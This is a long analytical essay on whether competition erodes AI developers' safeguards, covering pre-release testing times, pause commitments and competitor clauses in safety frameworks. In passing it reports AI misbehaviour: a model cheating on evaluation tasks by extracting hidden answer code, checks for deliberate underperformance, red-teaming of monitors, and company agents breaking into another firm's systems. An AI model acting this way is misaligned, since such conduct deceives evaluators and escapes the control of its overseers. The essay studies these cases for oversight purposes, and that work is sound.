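Competition should weaken a misuse classifier gradually rather than eliminate it early, even though the classifier protects people who will never pay for it. Once a developer has built one, it can run alongside the next model without delaying the release. Because it uses computing power and annoys customers by blocking harmless requests, the developer might block fewer topics or switch to a cheaper classifier, but has little reason to remove it altogether. The exception is a classifier for a new kind of danger, which may not be ready when the model is.

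A pause commitment places almost no burden on a developer until a model approaches the relevant capability threshold, when it may suddenly become the developer's most burdensome safeguard. The commitment should therefore last while the threshold is far away, even under intense competition, and face pressure as the threshold gets near. A developer that weakened it years in advance would probably have a reason other than competition.

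The table combines two levels of security against theft. A developer will pay to keep out criminals and rivals because it would lose business if they got in. Keeping out a large state's intelligence service costs much more, and much of the extra benefit may go to outsiders. Under competition, the ordinary protection should hold, but the most demanding level should be about as fragile as other safeguards that protect outsiders.

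Customer demand is also less protective than its score suggests, because customers can only punish faults they know about. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that developers may avoid studying flaws in products already on sale, or publicising what they find, because the findings could hurt sales or prompt regulators to act. A developer might therefore keep a visible protection for vulnerable users while neglecting research into whether its chatbot harms them.

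Reputation has a similar limit. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Trout points out that such an accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer would bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

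### What would count as evidence

Economists have isolated the effect of competition on careful work in at least one field. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, which gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began to predict how often other scientists would cite the result, then compared projects near the top of this scale with those near the bottom. The promising projects were 60 per cent more likely to end up in a race. Scientists finished them over two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

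The difficulty of working on important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain the poor quality of their structures. Adjusting for complexity barely changed the results. Government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures provided a more convincing check. They had less reason to be first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appeared in a journal, against more than 80 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen just as much in their promising projects, but it fell less. In a survey experiment, scientists who were led to believe that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

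There are few AI developers to compare, and no archive has scores for their safety tests, so a case that competition eroded a safeguard has to rest on several weaker kinds of evidence.

**Timing.** If competition caused a change, it should come soon after a rival's move. That timing is weak evidence by itself because rivals move so often. If they make a big release every three weeks, about two-thirds of all days fall within two weeks after one, so most of a developer's changes would too, even if it chose the dates at random. Some developers may also be careless whatever their rivals do. In the race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any move by their opponent, tended to choose it more often later, although the link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. A developer's change should therefore be compared with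 its own earlier conduct.

**A developer's statement** that it changed a safeguard because of competition is better evidence if it comes from an internal document than from a press release, since "our rivals forced us" can be a convenient excuse. The statement also has to be about the change in question. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", but a general worry does not explain why the company changed any particular rule.

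**Developers under more pressure should change their safeguards more.** To test this, we need a measure of pressure that doesn't depend on the safeguards, such as lost customers, shrinking cash or the gap between a developer's best model and its rival's. Askell and colleagues note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the second company is far behind, so we would expect a leader to become less careful as its lead shrinks.

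The argument also needs evidence that safeguards don't change in a similar way without competitive pressure. Hill and Stein used government-funded groups for this comparison. Such evidence is probably the hardest to find for AI, because nearly every frontier developer has rivals. A comparison within one company may be the best substitute. If a developer shortens its tests but leaves its classifiers alone in the same month, pressure to avoid delay explains the difference more easily than a general loss of interest in safety.

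### Other explanations

At least five other causes can produce a change that looks like erosion through competition.

| Explanation | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Political change | A new government dislikes the safeguard, or developers want its favour | Developers in that country change together, whatever their market position |
| New knowledge about risk | Research shows that the danger is smaller than people feared | The developer publishes the findings and independent experts find them convincing |
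| Cheaper methods | A faster test does the same job | Time and spending fall, but the test still finds as many problems |
| Poor original design | The rule was vague, unworkable or aimed at the wrong thing | The revision tightens some parts and loosens others |
| New legal duties | A law covers the same ground as the developer's own rule | The promise reappears in a legal compliance document |

Poor design is particularly hard to rule out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that when a developer gives no reasons for a change, outsiders struggle to tell whether it corrects a safeguard or just weakens it. Competition and poor design can also both contribute to a change. A developer that is losing customers will look harder for faults in a safeguard that delays its products than in one that doesn't, and the faults it finds may be real.

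Antitrust law can also keep developers from adopting a safeguard. Felstead argues that developers may avoid working together on safety because they fear an antitrust investigation. If they never agree on a joint pause, the reason may be rivalry or legal advice.

### The bias in published changes

Much of the evidence comes from what developers publish, and they disclose some things more fully than others. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of what they had changed. A reader relying on those accounts would have missed 64 per cent of the material changes, such as those that altered a commitment's scope, strength or consequences. That figure includes changes the accounts only hinted at, for instance by naming a general topic. Excluding those changes lowers it to 30 per cent.

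Developers were also less open about weakening their commitments. On the stricter count, they failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Anyone who relies on announcements will therefore miss a larger share of the erosion than of the improvement. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The measurements are also limited because language models did the first coding and all the independent checks. Two of the checking models agreed with the final codes on whether an account identified a change less often than researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

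Comparing the full texts avoids the problem of silence, but the result still depends on which changes are counted. Zhu found that about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting the 173 new commitments that developers added lowers that share to just under half. Neither figure shows whether the new commitments protect people as well as the old ones did.

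A more serious problem for the predicted order is that changes to written commitments are easier to see than changes in conduct. If a pause commitment and funding for alignment research eroded at the same time, the pause commitment would seem to erode first. A developer that never promised to pause would not appear in the record at all.

Safeguards that hold also attract less attention than those that fail. If we look only for what famous lapses have in common, we will miss the slow, invisible safeguards that survived. A fair test requires choosing the safeguards before finding out what happened to them.

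## Has testing before release been cut short?

Outside testing before release shares first place in the ranking, mainly because it takes time. The best-known evidence that a developer has shortened it is Cristina Criddle's April 2025 article in the *Financial Times*, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces at length in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Criddle relied on eight unnamed people "familiar with OpenAI's testing processes". Her sources said that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, had less than a week. They blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

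The article also raised doubts about what OpenAI tested. Testers sometimes worked on a checkpoint, an earlier version of the model that OpenAI changed before release. One former technical employee called this bad practice. Another complaint was that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning tests but had run them only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. In these tests, testers train a model further on specialised material, such as virology papers, to see how dangerous somebody could make it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o.

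OpenAI replied that the tests took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. It called the checkpoints "basically identical" to the released models, and said there was no agreed recipe for tests such as fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The insiders' account is fairly good evidence about motive because they were talking about this particular safeguard and had seen the tests. But they described only one company, and we can't tell how many of the eight insiders confirmed each detail.

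OpenAI had faced a similar accusation over GPT-4o in 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that the company sent launch party invitations before its safety team had run the tests, and quotes an insider as saying "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's own entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside red teamers with access for several months before the launch. These accounts could both be right, because the red teamers worked with snapshots from different stages of training. OpenAI may have given them months with early versions but rushed the check of the version it was about to release.

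### How long outside evaluators had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its results. The table combines part of that list with the *Financial Times* figure and reports by OpenAI and METR. Apollo Research, which appears in the table, tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests them for biological dangers.

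| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside testers | 6 months | Goldbach |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 10 weeks, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | METR |
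| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Under a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

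Some of these figures are imprecise. METR said its work on o3 took three weeks, so OpenAI's figure may count only working days. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks but tested it for three. The first two rows cover outside testers in general, whereas the others cover one or two organisations. Many releases are missing because nobody published how long the tests took.

Testing time clearly fell between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but it did not keep falling. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to four weeks for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, then dropped back to two weeks. At least one important evaluator had therefore gone from months of testing to days about seven months before the *Financial Times* reported the change, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The longer testing time for GPT-5 came after the bad publicity of April 2025, although METR's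 account does not link the two.

GPT-4 is also a weak baseline. OpenAI began recruiting testers for it in August 2022, three months before the launch of ChatGPT gave the company a mass market to compete for. That timing fits the idea that competition shortened later tests, but GPT-4 is only one model, and it may have been unusually worrying at the time.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given testers little time before a release. The British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and miclchen quotes Anthropic as calling this "fairly short notice". There are no comparable figures for Anthropic's earliest models, so we can't say that it has shortened its testing.

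The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the models in the table that were released since then, only GPT-5 got that much time. Evaluators who get three weeks or less usually have to skip designing new tests, adapting old ones and re-running those that failed, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

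### When a faster test is still the same test

OpenAI's reply about automation is plausible for some of the work. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used GPT-5 to check the records of 385 test runs for cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27 of them, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14. The same method caught 95 per cent of a set of cheating cases that METR already knew about, so reading only the flagged records saves a great deal of time and probably misses little. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

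Automation can also help testers redo a test that goes wrong. METR first received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and a second version three days later. On November 11 it learned that the second version was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally run the tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, two days after that warning. It could hardly have repeated much of its work by hand in that time. But a window of "two weeks" still gave METR only those two days to respond to the warning before its preliminary report.

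Running the tests is only part of the job, though. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer spends two weeks designing tests, six weeks running them and two weeks fixing the problems they reveal. If automation makes running the tests 20 times faster, the total falls from ten weeks to 4.3. To finish in one week, the developer would have to skip most of the design and repair work.

A developer can also save the design time by reusing old tests, if they still suit the new model. Reuse failed when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and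 counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust, so somebody still had to work out what the results meant after the tests had run.

Automation doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning. If OpenAI never fine-tuned its newer models to look for dangerous abilities, it skipped that test rather than speeding it up. The *Financial Times*'s sources said such tests were expensive, requiring outside experts, special data, engineers and computing power. OpenAI may therefore have been trying to save money as much as time. If so, this part of the story supports the keep-or-cut condition but is weaker evidence about delay.

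The direct way to settle the argument would be to run the old, slow testing programme and the new, fast one on the same model and count what each finds. Without that comparison, the most telling detail comes from a GPT-4 tester, who told the *Financial Times* that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week programme would catch such capabilities if testers already knew where to look, but probably not otherwise.

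### Problems that take weeks to find and fix

Testers need time partly because a model's first answers can understate its abilities. Getting the best performance out of a model, called elicitation, involves trying different prompts, giving the model tools and building a scaffold, the software that lets it work through a long task in steps. Testers use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next, so ten teams working for a day may not achieve as much as one team working for ten days.

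After six days with o1-preview, METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the abilities of that model and o1-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR made a similar point about o3, saying it had used only simple scaffolds and expected the model to score higher with more effort. Hurried tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

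Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and according to miclchen its actual testing time was shorter than that. Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

Trials with human volunteers are slower still. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit novices, give the model to only some of them, and wait while they carry out procedures such as growing cells, which more computing power can't speed up.

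Repairs also take time. A developer that retrains a model to fix one fault may introduce another, so it has to repeat tests that the model had already passed. If a problem appears two days before the scheduled launch, the developer has to rush the repair, release the model with a known fault, or accept an embarrassing delay.

Testing could start earlier, but that would make the checkpoint problem worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 working days that evaluators end up testing a version too different from the product. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* already lists a "near-final" version among those OpenAI evaluated. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI also gave outside assessors the launch candidates. A developer that wants a long test of the exact model it will sell has to finish the model and then delay its release, and competition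 increases what it stands to lose by waiting.

### Would more frequent releases explain it?

OpenAI released GPT-4o fourteen months after GPT-4, and it now releases models much more often. A company that launches a model every four months can't test each one for six months unless it tests several at once. Each model may also need less testing, since it may be a smaller step from the last. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seem less hasty given that METR had already examined GPT-5 and judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement on it.

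This is not the whole explanation, because testing time doesn't rise and fall with the gap between releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of evaluations that allows a rough check, counting only the OpenAI models that METR tested. Both o1-preview and GPT-5 came about four months after the previous major model in this group, but METR had six days with o1-preview and four weeks with GPT-5. The gap before o3 was only seven weeks, yet METR had twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5. Evaluators also had reason to want more time than usual with o1-preview, because it was OpenAI's first public "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

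These are only a few cases, and OpenAI released other models in between. Even a perfect match would not rule out competition as a cause, because companies watch their rivals when deciding how often to release models. Competition may shorten tests by making releases more frequent.

### Deeper access in 2026

Evaluators have gained more access to models and company information, which the table doesn't measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, another version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. Even so, METR argued that no traditional test before release could show whether future models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

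Evaluators have begun to get such access by working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

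An embedded evaluator can work while the company trains and uses its models, so the evaluation need not delay a launch. A developer under pressure may therefore accept it more readily than a month of testing at the end, but it still depends on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide what access outsiders get and rarely grant it more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI could also legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

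In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had also added a test that can cause delay, a "blocking" alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must undergo before its own staff can use them. The ranking implies that a company under pressure would resist such a check. But OpenAI reported the test after its agents had broken into another company's systems, when another escape would probably have harmed OpenAI more than a delay.

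## What happened to promises to pause?

Pause commitments tie with outside testing for first place in the ranking, because keeping such a promise could delay a developer far longer than any test. Anthropic made an unusually clear pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

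This promise had an exception from the start. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the original wording. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

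Over the next two years, Anthropic widened the exception and other developers wrote their own.

| Date | Framework | Position on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2023 | OpenAI, first version | None |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | None |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | May lower protections if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
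| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Adopting its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Counts only dangers that its own model would "uniquely enable" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | May lower protections to a level still above the rival's |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Drops the February sentence but keeps a narrower provision on security |
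| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Promises to delay only in two situations, both defined by what rivals do |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Keeps those two promises and "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

Under a clause from October 2024, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. The clause no longer required an emergency, a bad actor or a government's advice. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

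Anthropic still promised to wait until the required protections were ready, but it could now require less.

OpenAI attached stricter conditions in April 2025, in the same revision that dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. To lower its protections, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. These terms may not last, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

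In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September, but still wrote that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It also kept the option of reducing a model's security if the model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

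Meta promised to stop developing a model if it reaches the company's "critical" level of danger. A model reaches that level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival has already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model might never qualify, and the promise would never apply. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta uses the definition in practice.

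### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The safeguards Anthropic thinks developers need can differ greatly from those it promises to adopt itself. One threshold concerns models that could help a team backed by experts make biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, applied to more kinds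 of use, along with policy advice for governments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defined at the time as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
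- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a developer has the most to lose by waiting. They also don't cover a race in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, and it expects to have limited information in many cases. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, applying the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could not determine whether the model had passed a threshold.

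The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model that helped people make biological weapons but could not speed up research so dramatically would trigger neither promise.

Anthropic also now requires itself to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and report whether it meets the roadmap's safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it failed to reach it. The first goals included starting ambitious research projects on security and keeping central records of all critical AI development. By April, Anthropic had launched the security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. However, launching a project is fairly easy, and Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

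Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models, the protections in place and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are just as risky, Anthropic must describe how it compares with those competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must then approve the report. This procedure is more demanding than the old clause, which only required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation.

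Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. No Anthropic model met that condition when the policy took effect, although the company was already running trial reviews.

Later revisions strengthened some parts of the policy and loosened others. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in April the company gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

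Anthropic also kept revising the threshold on which its promises to delay depend. Under the July version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of progress. The second test would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, however much they contributed. The earlier wording could be read more broadly.

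### Why Anthropic gave up the old promise

The company's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described other problems with the old policy. The company had expected a model to cross each threshold clearly enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, however, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low but could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

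Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help once models became dangerous. Instead, it found "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which policymakers prioritized competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in the federal government. Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

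Duffy and Eadicicco reported in CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company was responding to competition. They also quoted its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and they took him to mean that safety mattered more than competition in the decision. The two are hard to separate, because Kaplan's reason for thinking a pause would not help was that competitors were "blazing ahead".

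Anthropic was at least explaining a change to this safeguard. But a company that wants to keep selling its products has an obvious reason to prefer the argument that pausing would make the world less safe.

The timing also fits the prediction that a pause commitment comes under pressure as its threshold approaches. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In a smaller case in May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that security at its third level of protections had to stop, eight days before announcing that it had activated that level. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by staff, which may well be true.

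In the same revision, Anthropic kept its misuse classifiers, which it said it had been able to introduce at reasonable cost, but gave up the promise that could have stopped its work for months. The ranking predicts this order. The political climate explains the difference less naturally, unless Anthropic had accepted the old promise only because it expected governments to impose similar rules on everyone.

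The impossible security requirements don't settle whether competition was to blame either. A developer without rivals would have faced the same technical problem, but it would have lost much less by waiting for a solution. Because Anthropic had rivals, waiting might have left it unable to compete.

Critics objected to Anthropic dropping its commitments, though not always to how it did so. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models based on arguments it found reasonable. But he thought breaking the commitments officially was more honest than breaking them silently later. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, blamed the developers for the race itself. He said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries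 grows* that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their promises into law. This criticism seems less fair to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, since Duffy and Eadicicco report that the company had recently given $20 million to a group campaigning for AI safeguards.

Some of the disagreement is about what one company can achieve alone. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, so one company's example can influence its rivals. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a product, and nobody knows whether rivals would copy a pause. A company that promises to pause only when its rivals are behind or equally careful won't find out.

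Anthropic was also in a dispute that week with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link to the new policy.

### The case for a competitor clause

The reasoning behind these clauses can be set out in four premises:

1. A rival has a model with the same dangerous ability as ours.
2. The rival's protections are weaker.
3. Lowering our protections to near the rival's level would therefore add little to the total risk.
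4. Our protections cost time or money that we could put to better use.

If all four are true, it seems pointless to keep the stronger protections. A filter on one company's chatbot would do little to stop a determined attacker if anyone can download an equally capable model that gives full instructions for a weapon. Williams and colleagues agree that it often makes sense to ask how much risk a model adds, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which they say is unusual in other industries. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer compare itself with a less safe rival.

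The first premise is hard to establish because developers struggle to measure even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on system cards and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Developers sometimes evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and this would help. But if a developer overestimates its rival's model, it will lower its own protections in response to a danger that does not exist.

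A company also can't easily confirm that a rival's protections are weak. The rival may keep some of them secret for security reasons, and others may not show in its model's answers. Two companies can also use different training methods and get equally good results. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers have rigorous ways of measuring how well their own protections work, let alone anyone else's. They add that competition may encourage a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's.

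Even with perfect information about the rival, the third premise depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say it holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. The first two conditions are questionable because an attacker might try only the most famous chatbot, or lack the skill and equipment to run a downloaded model. The last condition is unlikely to hold because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

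For accidents, the premise usually fails. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a second one that does the same will harm additional people. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has a one per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent. Escaped models might also interact in ways that make both more dangerous.

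If errors about the premises are independent, the probabilities multiply, so a developer that is 80 per cent sure of each of the first three can be only 51 per cent sure that all three are true.

Developers rarely state the fourth premise. Williams and colleagues suspect that developers worry about being at a disadvantage, but point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. In 2026, Anthropic gave a more public-spirited version of the premise, arguing that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer do useful research or influence policy. This may be true, but it could also excuse weakening almost any safeguard, since any safeguard that slows a developer down reduces its influence.

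### How small increases add up

A clause can erode protections even if developers never misjudge each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models together create a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Five developers each make four decisions a year about their protections, and each decision raises the total risk by a twentieth of its current level, which the developer considers acceptable. The first decision raises the risk from 1 to 1.05 per cent, an increase that seems too small to dispute. After the first year's 20 decisions the risk is 2.65 per cent, and after a second year it is about 7 per cent.

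Every developer kept to the same modest limit, but the baseline rose each time. If they had to measure against the original one per cent and count everyone's increases together, the total could never exceed 1.05 per cent. No developer can enforce that rule alone, because it would have to know the others' decisions and be able to stop them. Williams and colleagues therefore think this gradual erosion is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

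They also describe a faster route, in which one developer abandons a protection and several others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this, but only if OpenAI judges the rival correctly. Suppose two developers have both made this promise. The first's filter blocks 90 dangerous requests in 100, and the second's blocks 80. The first may drop only to 81, and the second may not drop at all, because its rival is still stronger. But suppose the first wrongly concludes that the second blocks only 60, and drops to 65. The second can then correctly observe that its rival is weaker and drop from 80 to 66. Both believe they have kept their promise, but attackers now get through much more often.

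Courts have heard a similar excuse to the one that a single company's conduct makes no difference. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at that mine, yet some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

### Has any developer used one?

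There is no clear public case of a developer invoking a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses permit but report no use of one. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause. In July 2026, Anthropic repeated that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, had not yet arisen. This suggests that it had not relied on its old clause either. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind and Meta include no promise to announce such a decision, so those companies could make one without outsiders noticing.

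A developer may also have little need to invoke a clause if it can rewrite the whole framework. Anthropic changed its general promise by citing the prospect that rivals would pass a threshold with weaker protections. It never had to show that a particular rival had done so. Counting how often developers invoke these clauses would therefore miss the most important case.

AI companies have still delayed some work, even though promises to pause have weakened. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026 and that Anthropic later postponed training its next model from November to January.

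### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares companies more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Most of the evidence was public, and the institute also sent the companies a survey. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

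| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases citing what competitors might do. The reviewers said these changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes.

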